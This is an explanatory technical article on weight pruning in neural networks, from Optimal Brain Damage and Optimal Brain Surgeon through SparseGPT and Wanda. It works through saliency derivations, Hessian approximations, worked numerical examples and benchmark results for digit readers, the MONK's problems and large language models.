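# Weight pruning from Optimal Brain Damage to SparseGPT and Wanda, and what it shows about neural network computation

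## What it means to prune a weight, and how the damage is measured

Weight pruning shrinks a trained neural network by setting some of its weights to zero. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The networks that read handwritten postal digits in 1989 had a few thousand weights, while language models, which predict and write text, have billions. Each weight requires memory and arithmetic every time the model runs. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so at 60% sparsity, 40% of the weights remain.

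Many trained networks tolerate a surprising amount of pruning. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) reported that a reasonable network can work as well or better after half or more of its weights are deleted. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed half of the 175 billion weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, without worsening its score on a standard test of text prediction.

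The choice of weights matters a great deal, though. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights at random, the error rose so fast that they could not draw the curve on the same scale. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) reports a similar result for WizardMath-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights tuned for mathematics. When a random 10% of its weights were dropped and the rest scaled up to compensate, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.22% to 0.38%. The scaling may have caused part of that drop, so the 1989 comparison is clearer evidence that the choice of weights matters.

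### Layers and masks

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the input vector $x$, and turns it into another list:

$$y = Wx + b$$

The weight matrix $W$ has a row for each output and a column for each input, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to output $i$. Researchers call one row, together with its output, a neuron. The offsets $b$ are few, and pruning usually leaves them alone. Before the next layer, the network applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, for instance replacing negative numbers with zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation.

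To prune a layer is to multiply $W$, entry by entry, by a table of ones and zeros called a mask. A small made-up layer shows the operation:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.1&0.3\\0.05&1.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M\odot W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0\\0&1.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

This mask removes the three weights with the smallest absolute values, a rule known as magnitude pruning. For the input (1, 2, 1), the full layer gives 0.9 and 2.05, and the pruned layer gives 0.8 and 2.0. The change is small partly because the two weights removed from the first row contributed −0.2 and +0.3, which nearly cancel. For the input (1, 2, 5), however, the full layer's first output is 2.1 and the pruned layer's is still 0.8, an error that tests on inputs like the first would miss.

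One-shot pruning deletes weights without retraining, though it may use a formula to adjust the remaining ones. Other methods hold the mask fixed while training the remaining weights further, often over several rounds of pruning and training. Retraining makes a large difference at high sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares methods by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words over which a model's prediction is spread. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, has a perplexity of about 20,000 on one test text after pruning with a one-shot method, but 17.5 after gradual pruning with adaptation along the way. However, a good score after retraining is weaker evidence that the deleted weights did nothing in the original model, because the remaining weights may have changed to compensate.

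### Why people prune, and why scattered zeros are slow

Early researchers pruned networks mainly to improve generalisation, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. A network with too many weights for its data can fit chance patterns in that data. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) report that as sparsity rises, accuracy on new examples typically improves a little, then stays level over an often long range, then drops quickly. Language models are pruned mostly to reduce the computing resources they need. Frantar and Alistarh note that a model with 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills at least 320 gigabytes and needs five graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes each to run.

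Zeroing half the weights saves less than half the memory, because a computer that stores only the remaining weights must also record their positions. It can do this with one bit per entry, marking whether the weight was kept, which shrinks a half-zero matrix of 16-bit weights to nine sixteenths of its original size. Listing the coordinates of each remaining weight takes more space. In a matrix with 100 million entries, each position takes 27 bits, more than the weight itself, so the "compressed" matrix is larger than the original.

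Speeding up the model is even harder, because GPUs are fast when they multiply solid blocks of numbers in a regular order. A zero in an arbitrary place saves no time unless the program can skip it quickly. According to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), at the moderate sparsities usual in language models, storing positions and accessing memory irregularly often add more overhead than the skipped arithmetic saves.

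There are two ways around this. The first is structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or layers. Deleting a neuron removes a row of one matrix and the matching column of the next, leaving ordinary, smaller matrices that any hardware handles well. But large blocks are much harder to remove than single weights. Frantar and Alistarh give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Current methods easily remove 90% of its single weights, but removing more than half of it in whole columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with long retraining.

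The compromise is a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Some NVIDIA, AMD and Meta chips support it, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that it made matrix multiplication about 1.6 times faster, but the LLaMA-7B model as a whole only 1.24 times faster.

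Unstructured pruning, which allows zeros anywhere, has recently begun to give speed-ups as well. *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) obtained a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times at 50% sparsity when multiplying a matrix by a single vector. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight* (2026) reports that no earlier program beat dense multiplication for batches of vectors at such sparsities, and presents the first that does so on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

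### What a deletion does to the error

Training lowers a single number, called the error or loss. For a network that reads digits, it may be the squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Each training step computes the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to every weight, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

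Now hold every weight fixed except one, and plot the error against it. After training, the weight sits at or near the bottom of a valley, and deleting it means moving from its value $w$ to zero. Close to the bottom a smooth valley has nearly the shape of a parabola, so the error rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2$$

where $h$ is the second derivative, the curvature of the valley. A weight of 2.0 in a shallow valley with curvature 0.1 costs 0.2 to remove. A weight of 0.5 in a steep one with curvature 4 costs 0.5. The smaller weight is the dearer one, and its saliency, the estimated rise in error on removal, is higher.

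Evidence from large models suggests that a weight's size does not always indicate its importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few weights are critical in two OLMo language models, but zeroing the largest weights of another model, Gemma-2-9B-it, did no harm.

For all the weights at once, the same reasoning gives a Taylor expansion:

$$E(w+\delta)-E(w) = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{higher terms}$$

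$w$ is the list of all weights, and $\delta$ is the list of changes to them. The change is $-w_i$ for each deleted weight and zero for the others, unless the pruning method also adjusts them. $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight, and its other entries measure how a change in one weight alters the slope for another.

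At the end of training the gradient term drops out. If the error still sloped in some direction, a small step that way would lower it, and training would not be finished. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the curvature term determines how much a small change raises the error. In practice this holds only roughly, because developers of large language models commonly stop when the computing budget runs out, with slopes that are small but not zero. The minimum is also one of the *training* error. The error on new examples can still slope at that point, so a pruned network could do better on them than the original. Finally, deleting half of all weights is a larger change than the small ones the expansion describes.

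The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian matter because the damage from deleting one weight depends on what happens to the others. Suppose two inputs to a neuron always carry the same value, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and suppose each weight is 1 and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. Deleting one weight raises the error from zero to $h/2$, while deleting both raises it to $2h$, four times as much. If we delete one and raise the other to 2, the error stays at zero.

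Scoring each weight separately ignores interactions between weights, but the full Hessian, which includes them, is enormous. It has about 6.5 million entries for the network of some 2,600 weights in Optimal Brain Damage, and would have around 3 × 10²² for a model with 175 billion weights. Optimal Brain Damage therefore keeps only the diagonal, while Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) uses the inverse of the whole matrix.

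### Test error, perplexity and zero-shot accuracy

Estimates of this kind guide the choice of weights to prune. Researchers then measure the actual effect by running the pruned network on data held back from training. For image classifiers, they usually report the test error, which is the share of new images the network labels wrongly, or its complement, top-1 accuracy. Papers often also give a compression rate, which *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) defines as the ratio of the number of weights before pruning to the number after, so a tenfold compression rate is 90% sparsity.

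For language models the main yardstick is perplexity. The model reads a test text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model that always divided its probability equally among eight tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 8. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with their method, Wanda, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26. The average loss per token therefore rose by ln(7.26/5.68), or 0.245 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) fell from 17.6% to 13.8%. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised perplexity to 17.29, which corresponds to a typical probability of 5.8%.

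The other common measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. It is easier to interpret than perplexity but noisier. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B with 2:4 sparsity scored 80.92% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, while the unpruned model scored 75.59%. The higher score is probably noise rather than a real improvement from pruning. Averages over several tasks are less noisy.

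The table shows both kinds of measurement at 50% sparsity. Perplexity is measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The benchmark averages can be compared only within a source, because each source uses different tasks and the Llama 3.1 averages include tests with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Change in loss per token (nats) | Benchmark average (%) | Source |
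|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, SparseGPT | 8.35 → 8.21 | −0.017 | 70.29 → 70.52 | Frantar and Alistarh |
| LLaMA-7B, Wanda | 5.68 → 7.26 | +0.245 | 59.99 → 54.21 | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 5.84 → 7.80 | +0.289 | 61.52 → 53.16 | Kong and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B, SparseGPT | 2.64 → 4.94 | +0.627 | 70.62 → 65.77 | Kong and colleagues |

In the last two rows, from *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), pruning raised the larger model's per-token loss by more than twice as much as the smaller model's, but lowered its benchmark score by fewer points. One possible explanation, which these results fit but don't establish, is that pruning erases memorised passages first. The larger model's unpruned perplexity of 2.64 on Wikipedia text is low enough to suggest that it partly recalls the articles. If pruning erased those memories, perplexity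 would rise while multiple-choice scores mostly would not change.

Perplexity also depends on the calibration data, the small sample of text that many one-shot methods run through the model before choosing which weights to remove. Sun and colleagues, who calibrated on general web text, report a perplexity of 6.51 for LLaMA-2-7B pruned by SparseGPT to 50% sparsity. Kong and colleagues report 6.09 for the same setup, but they calibrated on the training portion of WikiText itself. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap, which is larger than the gap between SparseGPT and Wanda in either paper.

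So "little measured loss" always means little loss on a particular text or set of questions. It doesn't show whether the deleted weights did nothing, duplicated the work of other weights, or mattered only for things that nobody measured.

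## Optimal Brain Damage on a digit-reading network, 1989

Le Cun and colleagues developed Optimal Brain Damage at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where they were training networks to read ZIP codes from US mail. They had limited labelled digits and wanted a network small enough to generalise well but large enough to represent the data. A smaller network should also need fewer training examples and run faster. They used the number of non-zero weights as a rough measure of complexity.

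The difficulty was deciding which weights to delete first. A polynomial fit can be made smoother by dropping the highest powers, but a neural network's weights have no such natural order. A common approach was magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first on the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". Le Cun and colleagues set out to calculate each weight's saliency instead.

Other researchers were already shrinking networks during training. Plain weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly less than one at each step, so weights that the training data do not reinforce shrink toward zero, but it shrinks large weights at the same rate as small ones. Hanson and Pratt's *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* describes a variant by David Rumelhart that adds a penalty of $w^2/(1+w^2)$ to the error for each weight. This penalty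 levels off for large weights, so it mainly shrinks small ones. Penalties of this general kind made training less reliable. In Hanson and Pratt's tests on parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), as many as 75% of runs failed to converge.

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, removed whole units instead. They imagined a gate on each unit's output and estimated the unit's relevance from the slope of the error as the gate began to close. In one test, input A alone determined the answer, and input B was only correlated with it. After training, A had a weight of 3.15 and B had a weight of 1.23, but their estimated relevances were 0.46 and −0.03, so judging by weight size would greatly overestimate B's importance. The slope of a squared error shrinks to zero as the outputs approach their targets, which makes it a poor measure of relevance in a well-trained network. Mozer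 and Smolensky therefore computed relevance from the absolute error. Le Cun and colleagues kept the squared error and used its second derivative.

### Saliency from three approximations

The derivation starts from the Taylor expansion given earlier. With $u_i$ for the weights, $g_i$ and $h_{ij}$ for the entries of the gradient and the Hessian, and the single-weight terms separated from the pairs, it is

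$$\delta E=\sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j+O(\|\delta u\|^3)$$

Three approximations remove everything except the second sum:

- The extremal approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which discards the first sum.
- The diagonal approximation assumes that deleting several weights does as much damage as the separate deletions added together. This discards the third sum, the interactions between pairs.
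- The quadratic approximation assumes that the error surface is nearly a parabola, which discards the higher-order remainder.

Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, so its saliency is

$$s_k=\tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

If all the curvatures $h_{kk}$ were equal, the formula would rank the weights by magnitude. At a minimum of the training error, no curvature is negative, so the formula never predicts that deleting a weight will lower that error.

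The alternative is to delete each weight in turn and measure the error. With about 2,600 weights and 9,300 training examples, ranking the weights once this way takes about 24 million runs of the network.

The extremal approximation, which drops the slope term, can lead to worse pruning when a network is away from a minimum. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, removed 98.85% of the weights of a small digit classifier in 140 rounds, recomputing the saliencies each round without retraining between rounds. Before any retraining, the classifier's error on held-out digits rose by about 65 percentage points with the 1989 formula and by 15 points with a version that kept the slope term. The original procedure retrains between rounds, which brings the network back near a minimum.

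### Computing the curvatures in one backward pass

Computing the saliencies requires only the diagonal of the Hessian, which Le Cun and colleagues obtained with a variant of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient. Backpropagation starts at the output layer and works towards the input, using the first derivatives in each layer to compute those in the layer below. The variant computes second derivatives in the same way.

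Let $a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$ be the total input to unit $i$, and $x_i=f(a_i)$ its output, where $f$ is the fixed nonlinear function. A change in $w_{ij}$ changes $a_i$ in proportion to $x_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial w_{ij}^2}=\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial a_i^2}\,x_j^2$$

The curvature with respect to $a_i$ comes from the units $l$ in the next layer:

$$\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial a_i^2}\approx f'(a_i)^2\sum_l w_{li}^2\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial a_l^2}+f''(a_i)\sum_l w_{li}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_l}$$

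At an output unit with target $d_i$, the recursion starts from $2f'(a_i)^2-2(d_i-x_i)f''(a_i)$. The program repeats the pass for every training example and averages the results, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Dropping the terms with $f''$ guarantees that no estimate is negative. According to Laurent and colleagues, this simplified version is the one used in practice.

In the first of these equations, a weight's saliency for a single example is half the curvature at the receiving unit times $(w_{ij}x_j)^2$, the square of what the connection contributes. Saliency therefore depends on the input and the curvature as well as the weight's magnitude. If the curvature is 1, a weight of 0.3 on an input of 1 has a saliency of 0.045, while a weight of 0.9 on an input of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.004. Removing the larger weight is predicted to increase the error only about one-eleventh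 as much. Wanda, the 2023 method for language models, applies this idea one layer at a time by ranking weights by their size times the size of their inputs.

The backward rule is also an approximation. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exact curvature at a unit depends on every pair of units in the next layer, so the computation required grows with the square of the layer's width. The backward rule keeps only the terms that pair a unit with itself. The method therefore ignores interactions both when it computes the saliencies and when it adds them up.

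The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the second derivative $h_{kk}$ for each weight.
4. Compute the saliencies $s_k=h_{kk}u_k^2/2$.
5. Sort the weights by saliency and delete some of the lowest.
6. Return to step 2.

Deleted weights stay frozen at zero. Le Cun and colleagues also mention gentler variants, such as shrinking low-saliency weights instead of zeroing them, or letting deleted weights adapt again.

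### What happened to the digit reader

The network took a 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit and had ten outputs, one per digit. Even before pruning, it had only 2,578 weights for its 98,442 connections, because many connections shared a weight (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). In the first layer, the network applied a detector with 26 weights at 576 positions in the image, so deleting one of those weights removed 576 connections. Le Cun and colleagues calculated the curvature for a shared weight by adding up the second derivatives of its connections, which leaves out the interactions among them.

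"Optimal Brain Damage" lists approximately 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report 9,298 handwritten digits from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and 3,349 printed digits, which they divided into 9,840 for training and 2,707 for testing. The pruning paper probably mistook the counts of handwritten and printed digits for the sizes of the training and test sets. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, since both versions describe about 12,650 digits.

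Le Cun and colleagues first deleted weights without retraining. Deleting in order of saliency raised the training error considerably less than deleting in order of magnitude, and random deletion raised it far more than either. When they then retrained the pruned networks, the error on both the training and the test digits stayed almost the same with up to about 1,500 weights deleted, roughly 60% of the total. They plotted the error in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which one decibel is a change of about 26%, so the error could change by several per cent while the curve still looked flat.

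They did not report results for magnitude pruning after retraining, and later evidence suggests that retraining would have removed much of saliency's advantage. Laurent and colleagues compared the two methods on three image classifiers at sparsities above 95%. The table gives the rise in error on held-out images after retraining, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Network and images | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage |
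|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.1 |
| VGG11, small photographs | 0.2 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |
| 18-layer residual network, small photographs | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

A good saliency estimate matters most when the network won't be retrained. Across all runs on the two photograph classifiers, the damage right after pruning barely predicted the error after retraining, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.20, though the correlation was 0.67 for the digit network.

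### A cut that raised the error and improved the reading

Le Cun and colleagues used Optimal Brain Damage to help design the 2,578-weight network. Its predecessor had about 10,000 weights, and they charted each weight's saliency to see which parts of the design to keep. They were surprised to find that several large groups of weights were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights.

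The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only 50% on the test set, and the network misread a smaller share of the test digits than before.

These results are compatible because squared error measures how far the outputs are from their targets, while classification error depends only on which output is highest. The target was +1 for the correct digit's output and −1 for the other nine. Suppose the correct output is 0.9 and the others are −0.9. The squared error, summed over the ten outputs, is 0.1. If the outputs weaken to 0.4 and −0.4, the squared error rises 36-fold to 3.6, but the network still gives the right answer. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

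Saliency estimates the rise in *training* error, which was the worst guide of the three measures here. Removing the layer greatly increased training error but slightly improved the result the post office would care about. A pruning method can therefore predict one measure accurately while another moves in the opposite direction.

Further design changes brought the total reduction in parameters to a factor of four, and automatic deletion then removed more than half of the rest. The final network was significantly faster and slightly more accurate than the original.

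### Why the prediction fails after 30%

The sum of the deleted weights' saliencies predicts the training error before retraining. The prediction agreed well with the measured error up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the measured error exceeded the prediction.

Le Cun and colleagues give two reasons. As pruning continues, larger weights have to be deleted, and the changes become too big for the quadratic approximation. The interactions between deleted weights, which the formula ignores, also grow faster than the individual terms. There are about 320,000 pairs among 800 deleted weights and 1.1 million among 1,500.

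The effect is clearer if the earlier example has ten inputs that always carry the same value instead of two. If each has a weight of 1 and the error is $\tfrac12h(w_1+\dots+w_{10}-10)^2$, each weight has a saliency of $h/2$. The formula therefore predicts that deleting $m$ of them will raise the error by $hm/2$, but the true increase is $hm^2/2$. The prediction is exact for one deletion, but the true increase is three times the predicted one for three deletions and ten times for all ten. The prediction is too low because each saliency is calculated with the other nine weights in place.

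Deleting weights whose contributions cancel has the opposite effect, making the error lower than forecast. In the digit reader, the measured error was above the forecast, which suggests that deletions reinforced each other more often than they cancelled, although the higher-order terms may explain part of the gap.

Retraining can repair this kind of damage. If pruning removes three of the ten weights, the other seven can grow from 1 to 10/7 and bring the error back to zero. Their saliencies also rise, so the next round of pruning uses a corrected ranking. The 60% result may depend heavily on this retraining, so it doesn't show that the 1,500 deleted weights contributed nothing before pruning.

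Deleting a few weights at a time and recomputing the formula between rounds helps even without retraining. When Laurent and colleagues used the 1989 formula to delete weights in one large cut, with no penalty on the size of the step, the method diverged in all five runs. Spreading the same deletions over many rounds greatly reduced the damage.

Many later methods also score weights one at a time, as *Fast as CHITA* (2023) points out. It names the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon of 2022 as an attempt to choose the whole set of weights to remove together. *S$^3$* (2026) extends the 1989 formula to blocks of weights by adding up the saliencies inside each block, which still leaves out interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork first challenged scoring weights separately much earlier, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. They found large off-diagonal terms in the Hessian of every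 problem they examined and argued that ignoring these terms makes Optimal Brain Damage delete the wrong weights.

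## Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, the MONK's problems and NETtalk, 1992

Hassibi and Stork's alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian. Each time it deletes a weight, it adjusts all the others by a formula, without further training. The two worked at Ricoh's research centre in California. Their colleague Wolff (1992) announced the method to a Usenet newsgroup that September in *Paper available on Neuroprose archive*.

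### Deleting one weight and adjusting the rest

As before, a change $\delta$ in the weights of a fully trained network raises the error by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Hassibi and Stork let every weight move, not only the deleted one, and looked for the cheapest combined change that brings weight $q$ to zero:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^{\top}\delta+w_q=0$$

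Here $e_q$ is a list with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, so the constraint requires weight $q$ to change by exactly $-w_q$. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number $\lambda$ that multiplies the constraint and joins it to the quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\lambda\,(e_q^{\top}\delta+w_q)$$

At the best $\delta$, the derivative with respect to each entry of $\delta$ is zero. This gives $H\delta+\lambda e_q=0$, or $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, which is column $q$ of the inverse Hessian times $-\lambda$. Entry $q$ of that column is $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so the constraint becomes $-\lambda[H^{-1}]_{qq}+w_q=0$, and

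$$\lambda=\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The original paper skips this step, but *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), which adapts the method to limit social bias in pruned language models, includes it. Substituting $\lambda$ back gives the change to all the weights and the resulting rise in error:

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad L_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

The new saliency, $L_q$, has the same form as the 1989 formula, with $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ in place of $h_{qq}$. This new term is the curvature along weight $q$ when the other weights adjust to minimize the error, and it is never larger than $h_{qq}$, the curvature with those weights held fixed.

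For a single neuron that outputs a weighted sum and whose error is half the squared difference between output and target, $h_{qq}$ is the average square of input $q$, and $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the average square of what remains of input $q$ after the best linear prediction from the other inputs. If the other inputs can reproduce input $q$ almost perfectly, deleting its weight and adjusting the others barely raises the error, even if the weight is large.

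The two older rules are special cases of Optimal Brain Surgeon. If $H$ is diagonal, then $[H^{-1}]_{qq}=1/h_{qq}$, so the saliency becomes $\tfrac12h_{qq}w_q^2$, as in Optimal Brain Damage, and the other weights don't change. If $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the result is magnitude pruning.

### Three weights and three rules

Suppose a network has three weights, with these values and this Hessian:

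$$w=(1,\ 1.1,\ 1.2),\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.9&0\\1.9&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry of 1.9 means the first two weights have nearly the same effect, while the third acts independently of them. Inverting the upper-left block requires dividing by its determinant, $2\times2-1.9\times1.9=0.39$, which gives $[H^{-1}]_{11}=[H^{-1}]_{22}=2/0.39\approx5.128$ and $[H^{-1}]_{21}=-1.9/0.39\approx-4.872$. For the third weight, $[H^{-1}]_{33}=1$.

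| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage saliency | 1 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency | 0.0975 | 0.118 | 0.72 |

Magnitude pruning removes weight 1, which raises the error by 1. Optimal Brain Damage removes weight 3, which raises the error by 0.72. Optimal Brain Surgeon also removes weight 1, but it increases weight 2 by 4.872/5.128 = 0.95, from 1.1 to 2.05, so the error rises by only 0.0975.

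Retraining would make up for the magnitude rule's choice, because with weight 1 fixed at zero, training would move weight 2 to 2.05 by itself. But it can't make up for Optimal Brain Damage's choice, because neither remaining weight can replace weight 3. If each rule deletes a second weight and the network is retrained after each deletion, all three rules leave only weight 2, at 2.05, with a total rise of 0.8175.

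The example also shows that a low saliency means other weights can compensate for a weight's removal, not that the weight does nothing. Before pruning, weight 2 has a saliency of 0.118, almost as low as that of weight 1. After weight 1 is deleted and weight 2 is adjusted to compensate, the saliency of weight 2 is 4.20, about 36 times as high. This is why Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight at a time and recomputes everything after each deletion.

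### Building the inverse one example at a time

Inverting the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight, seemed impractical for networks with thousands of weights. Hassibi and Stork avoided inverting it directly by using an approximation that made its inverse easier to compute.

The second derivative of a squared error has two parts. One contains products of the output's slopes with respect to the weights. The other contains the output's own curvature, multiplied by the difference between the target and the output. In a well-trained network that difference is small, so Hassibi and Stork dropped the second part. For a network with one output and $P$ training examples, this leaves

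$$H\approx\frac1P\sum_{k=1}^{P}X_kX_k^{\top}$$

where $X_k$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to every weight for example $k$. They defended the approximation even late in pruning, when the differences are no longer small. Part of what separates outputs from targets is noise in the data, and the aim at that stage is to keep the outputs where they are, without chasing the noise.

Because $H$ is now a sum with one term per example, a program can add the terms one by one and update the inverse each time with a standard identity:

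$$H_{m+1}^{-1}=H_m^{-1}-\frac{H_m^{-1}X_{m+1}X_{m+1}^{\top}H_m^{-1}}{P+X_{m+1}^{\top}H_m^{-1}X_{m+1}},\qquad H_0^{-1}=\alpha^{-1}I$$

The small constant $\alpha$, between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, gives the recursion an invertible starting point. The recursion therefore produces the inverse of $H+\alpha I$ instead of $H$, which has the same effect as adding a small penalty on large changes to the weights. The penalty is useful because the quadratic approximation is less reliable for large changes.

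Each update multiplies an $n$ by $n$ matrix by a list of $n$ numbers and then corrects every entry of the matrix, which takes on the order of $n^2$ operations for $n$ weights. A pass through all $P$ examples therefore takes on the order of $Pn^2$ operations, as much as computing $H$ itself. With several outputs, the program makes one update per output for each example. For the 1989 digit reader, with 2,578 weights, ten outputs and about 9,300 examples, that is roughly 600 billion multiplications for a single deletion. Optimal Brain Damage ranked all the weights with about as much work as computing one gradient.

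The complete procedure is:

1. Train a reasonably large network to a minimum of the error.
2. Compute $H^{-1}$.
3. Find the weight with the smallest $L_q$. If $L_q$ is much smaller than the current error, delete that weight. Otherwise stop, and perhaps retrain.
4. Adjust all the remaining weights with the formula for $\delta$, and return to step 2.

### One deletion from an XOR network

The first test was the XOR problem, in which the output should be one when exactly one of two inputs is one. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with two hidden units and nine weights, including biases, until it had zero error on all four input patterns. They then used each method to delete one weight.

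Magnitude pruning deleted a connection into the output unit, and the two second-order methods deleted different connections into the same hidden unit. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the problem, and it did so without retraining. The other two could not get back to zero error even with further training. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a correct weight every time, while the older methods did so only sometimes. They did not report the number of runs.

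They took this as evidence against the common hope that a network can recover through training after many wrong deletions, which they called "wishful thinking". XOR tests that hope severely, because a network with two hidden units has almost no spare capacity. Larger networks have many more ways to recover, and the photograph classifiers tested by Laurent and colleagues did recover after retraining.

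XOR also suits Optimal Brain Surgeon particularly well. Its four examples contribute four terms to the approximate Hessian of a nine-weight network, so the weights can move in at least five independent directions without changing the predicted error. Changes along these directions differ only in the penalty from $\alpha$, so the method tends to delete the weight that can reach zero with the least total movement of all the weights.

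### The MONK's problems

The MONK's problems are three classification tasks from a 1991 competition between learning programs. Thrun (1991) summarised the competition in *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*. Each example has six attributes with two to four possible values each, giving 432 possible cases, and a simple logical rule determines the label. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists the rules. In the table, $a_1$ to $a_6$ are the attributes, and the last two columns apply to the network before and after pruning.

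| Problem | Rule for a positive label | Weights before and after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | $a_1=a_2$, or $a_5=1$ | 58 → 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK-2 | exactly two attributes equal 1 | 39 → 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK-3, with 5% noise in the training labels | $a_5=3$ and $a_4=1$, or $a_5\neq4$ and $a_2\neq3$ | 39 → 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Optimal Brain Surgeon removed 76% of the weights on MONK-1, 62% on MONK-2 and 90% on MONK-3 without retraining, and accuracy stayed the same to the last reported digit. A follow-up paper reports that 16 weights remained on MONK-2, rather than the 15 first reported.

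The starting networks were Thrun's competition entries, which he had trained with weight decay. Their weight counts show that they were fully connected, although Wolff's announcement described two of them as the product of magnitude-based pruning. One input for each possible attribute value makes 17 inputs, and a fully connected network with 17 inputs and one output has 58 weights, including offsets, if it has three hidden units and 39 if it has two. So these results show how much Optimal Brain Surgeon could remove, but they don't compare it with another pruning method. Hassibi and Stork wrote that Thrun's networks had outperformed every other approach in the competition, but five other programs reached 100% on MONK-3.

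The four-weight network for MONK-3 probably computes only the second half of the rule, "$a_5\neq4$ and $a_2\neq3$". That half alone gives the right answer for all but 12 of the 432 cases, or 97.2%, which matches the network's score. The 39-weight network had the same score, so pruning may have preserved its mistakes along with its correct answers.

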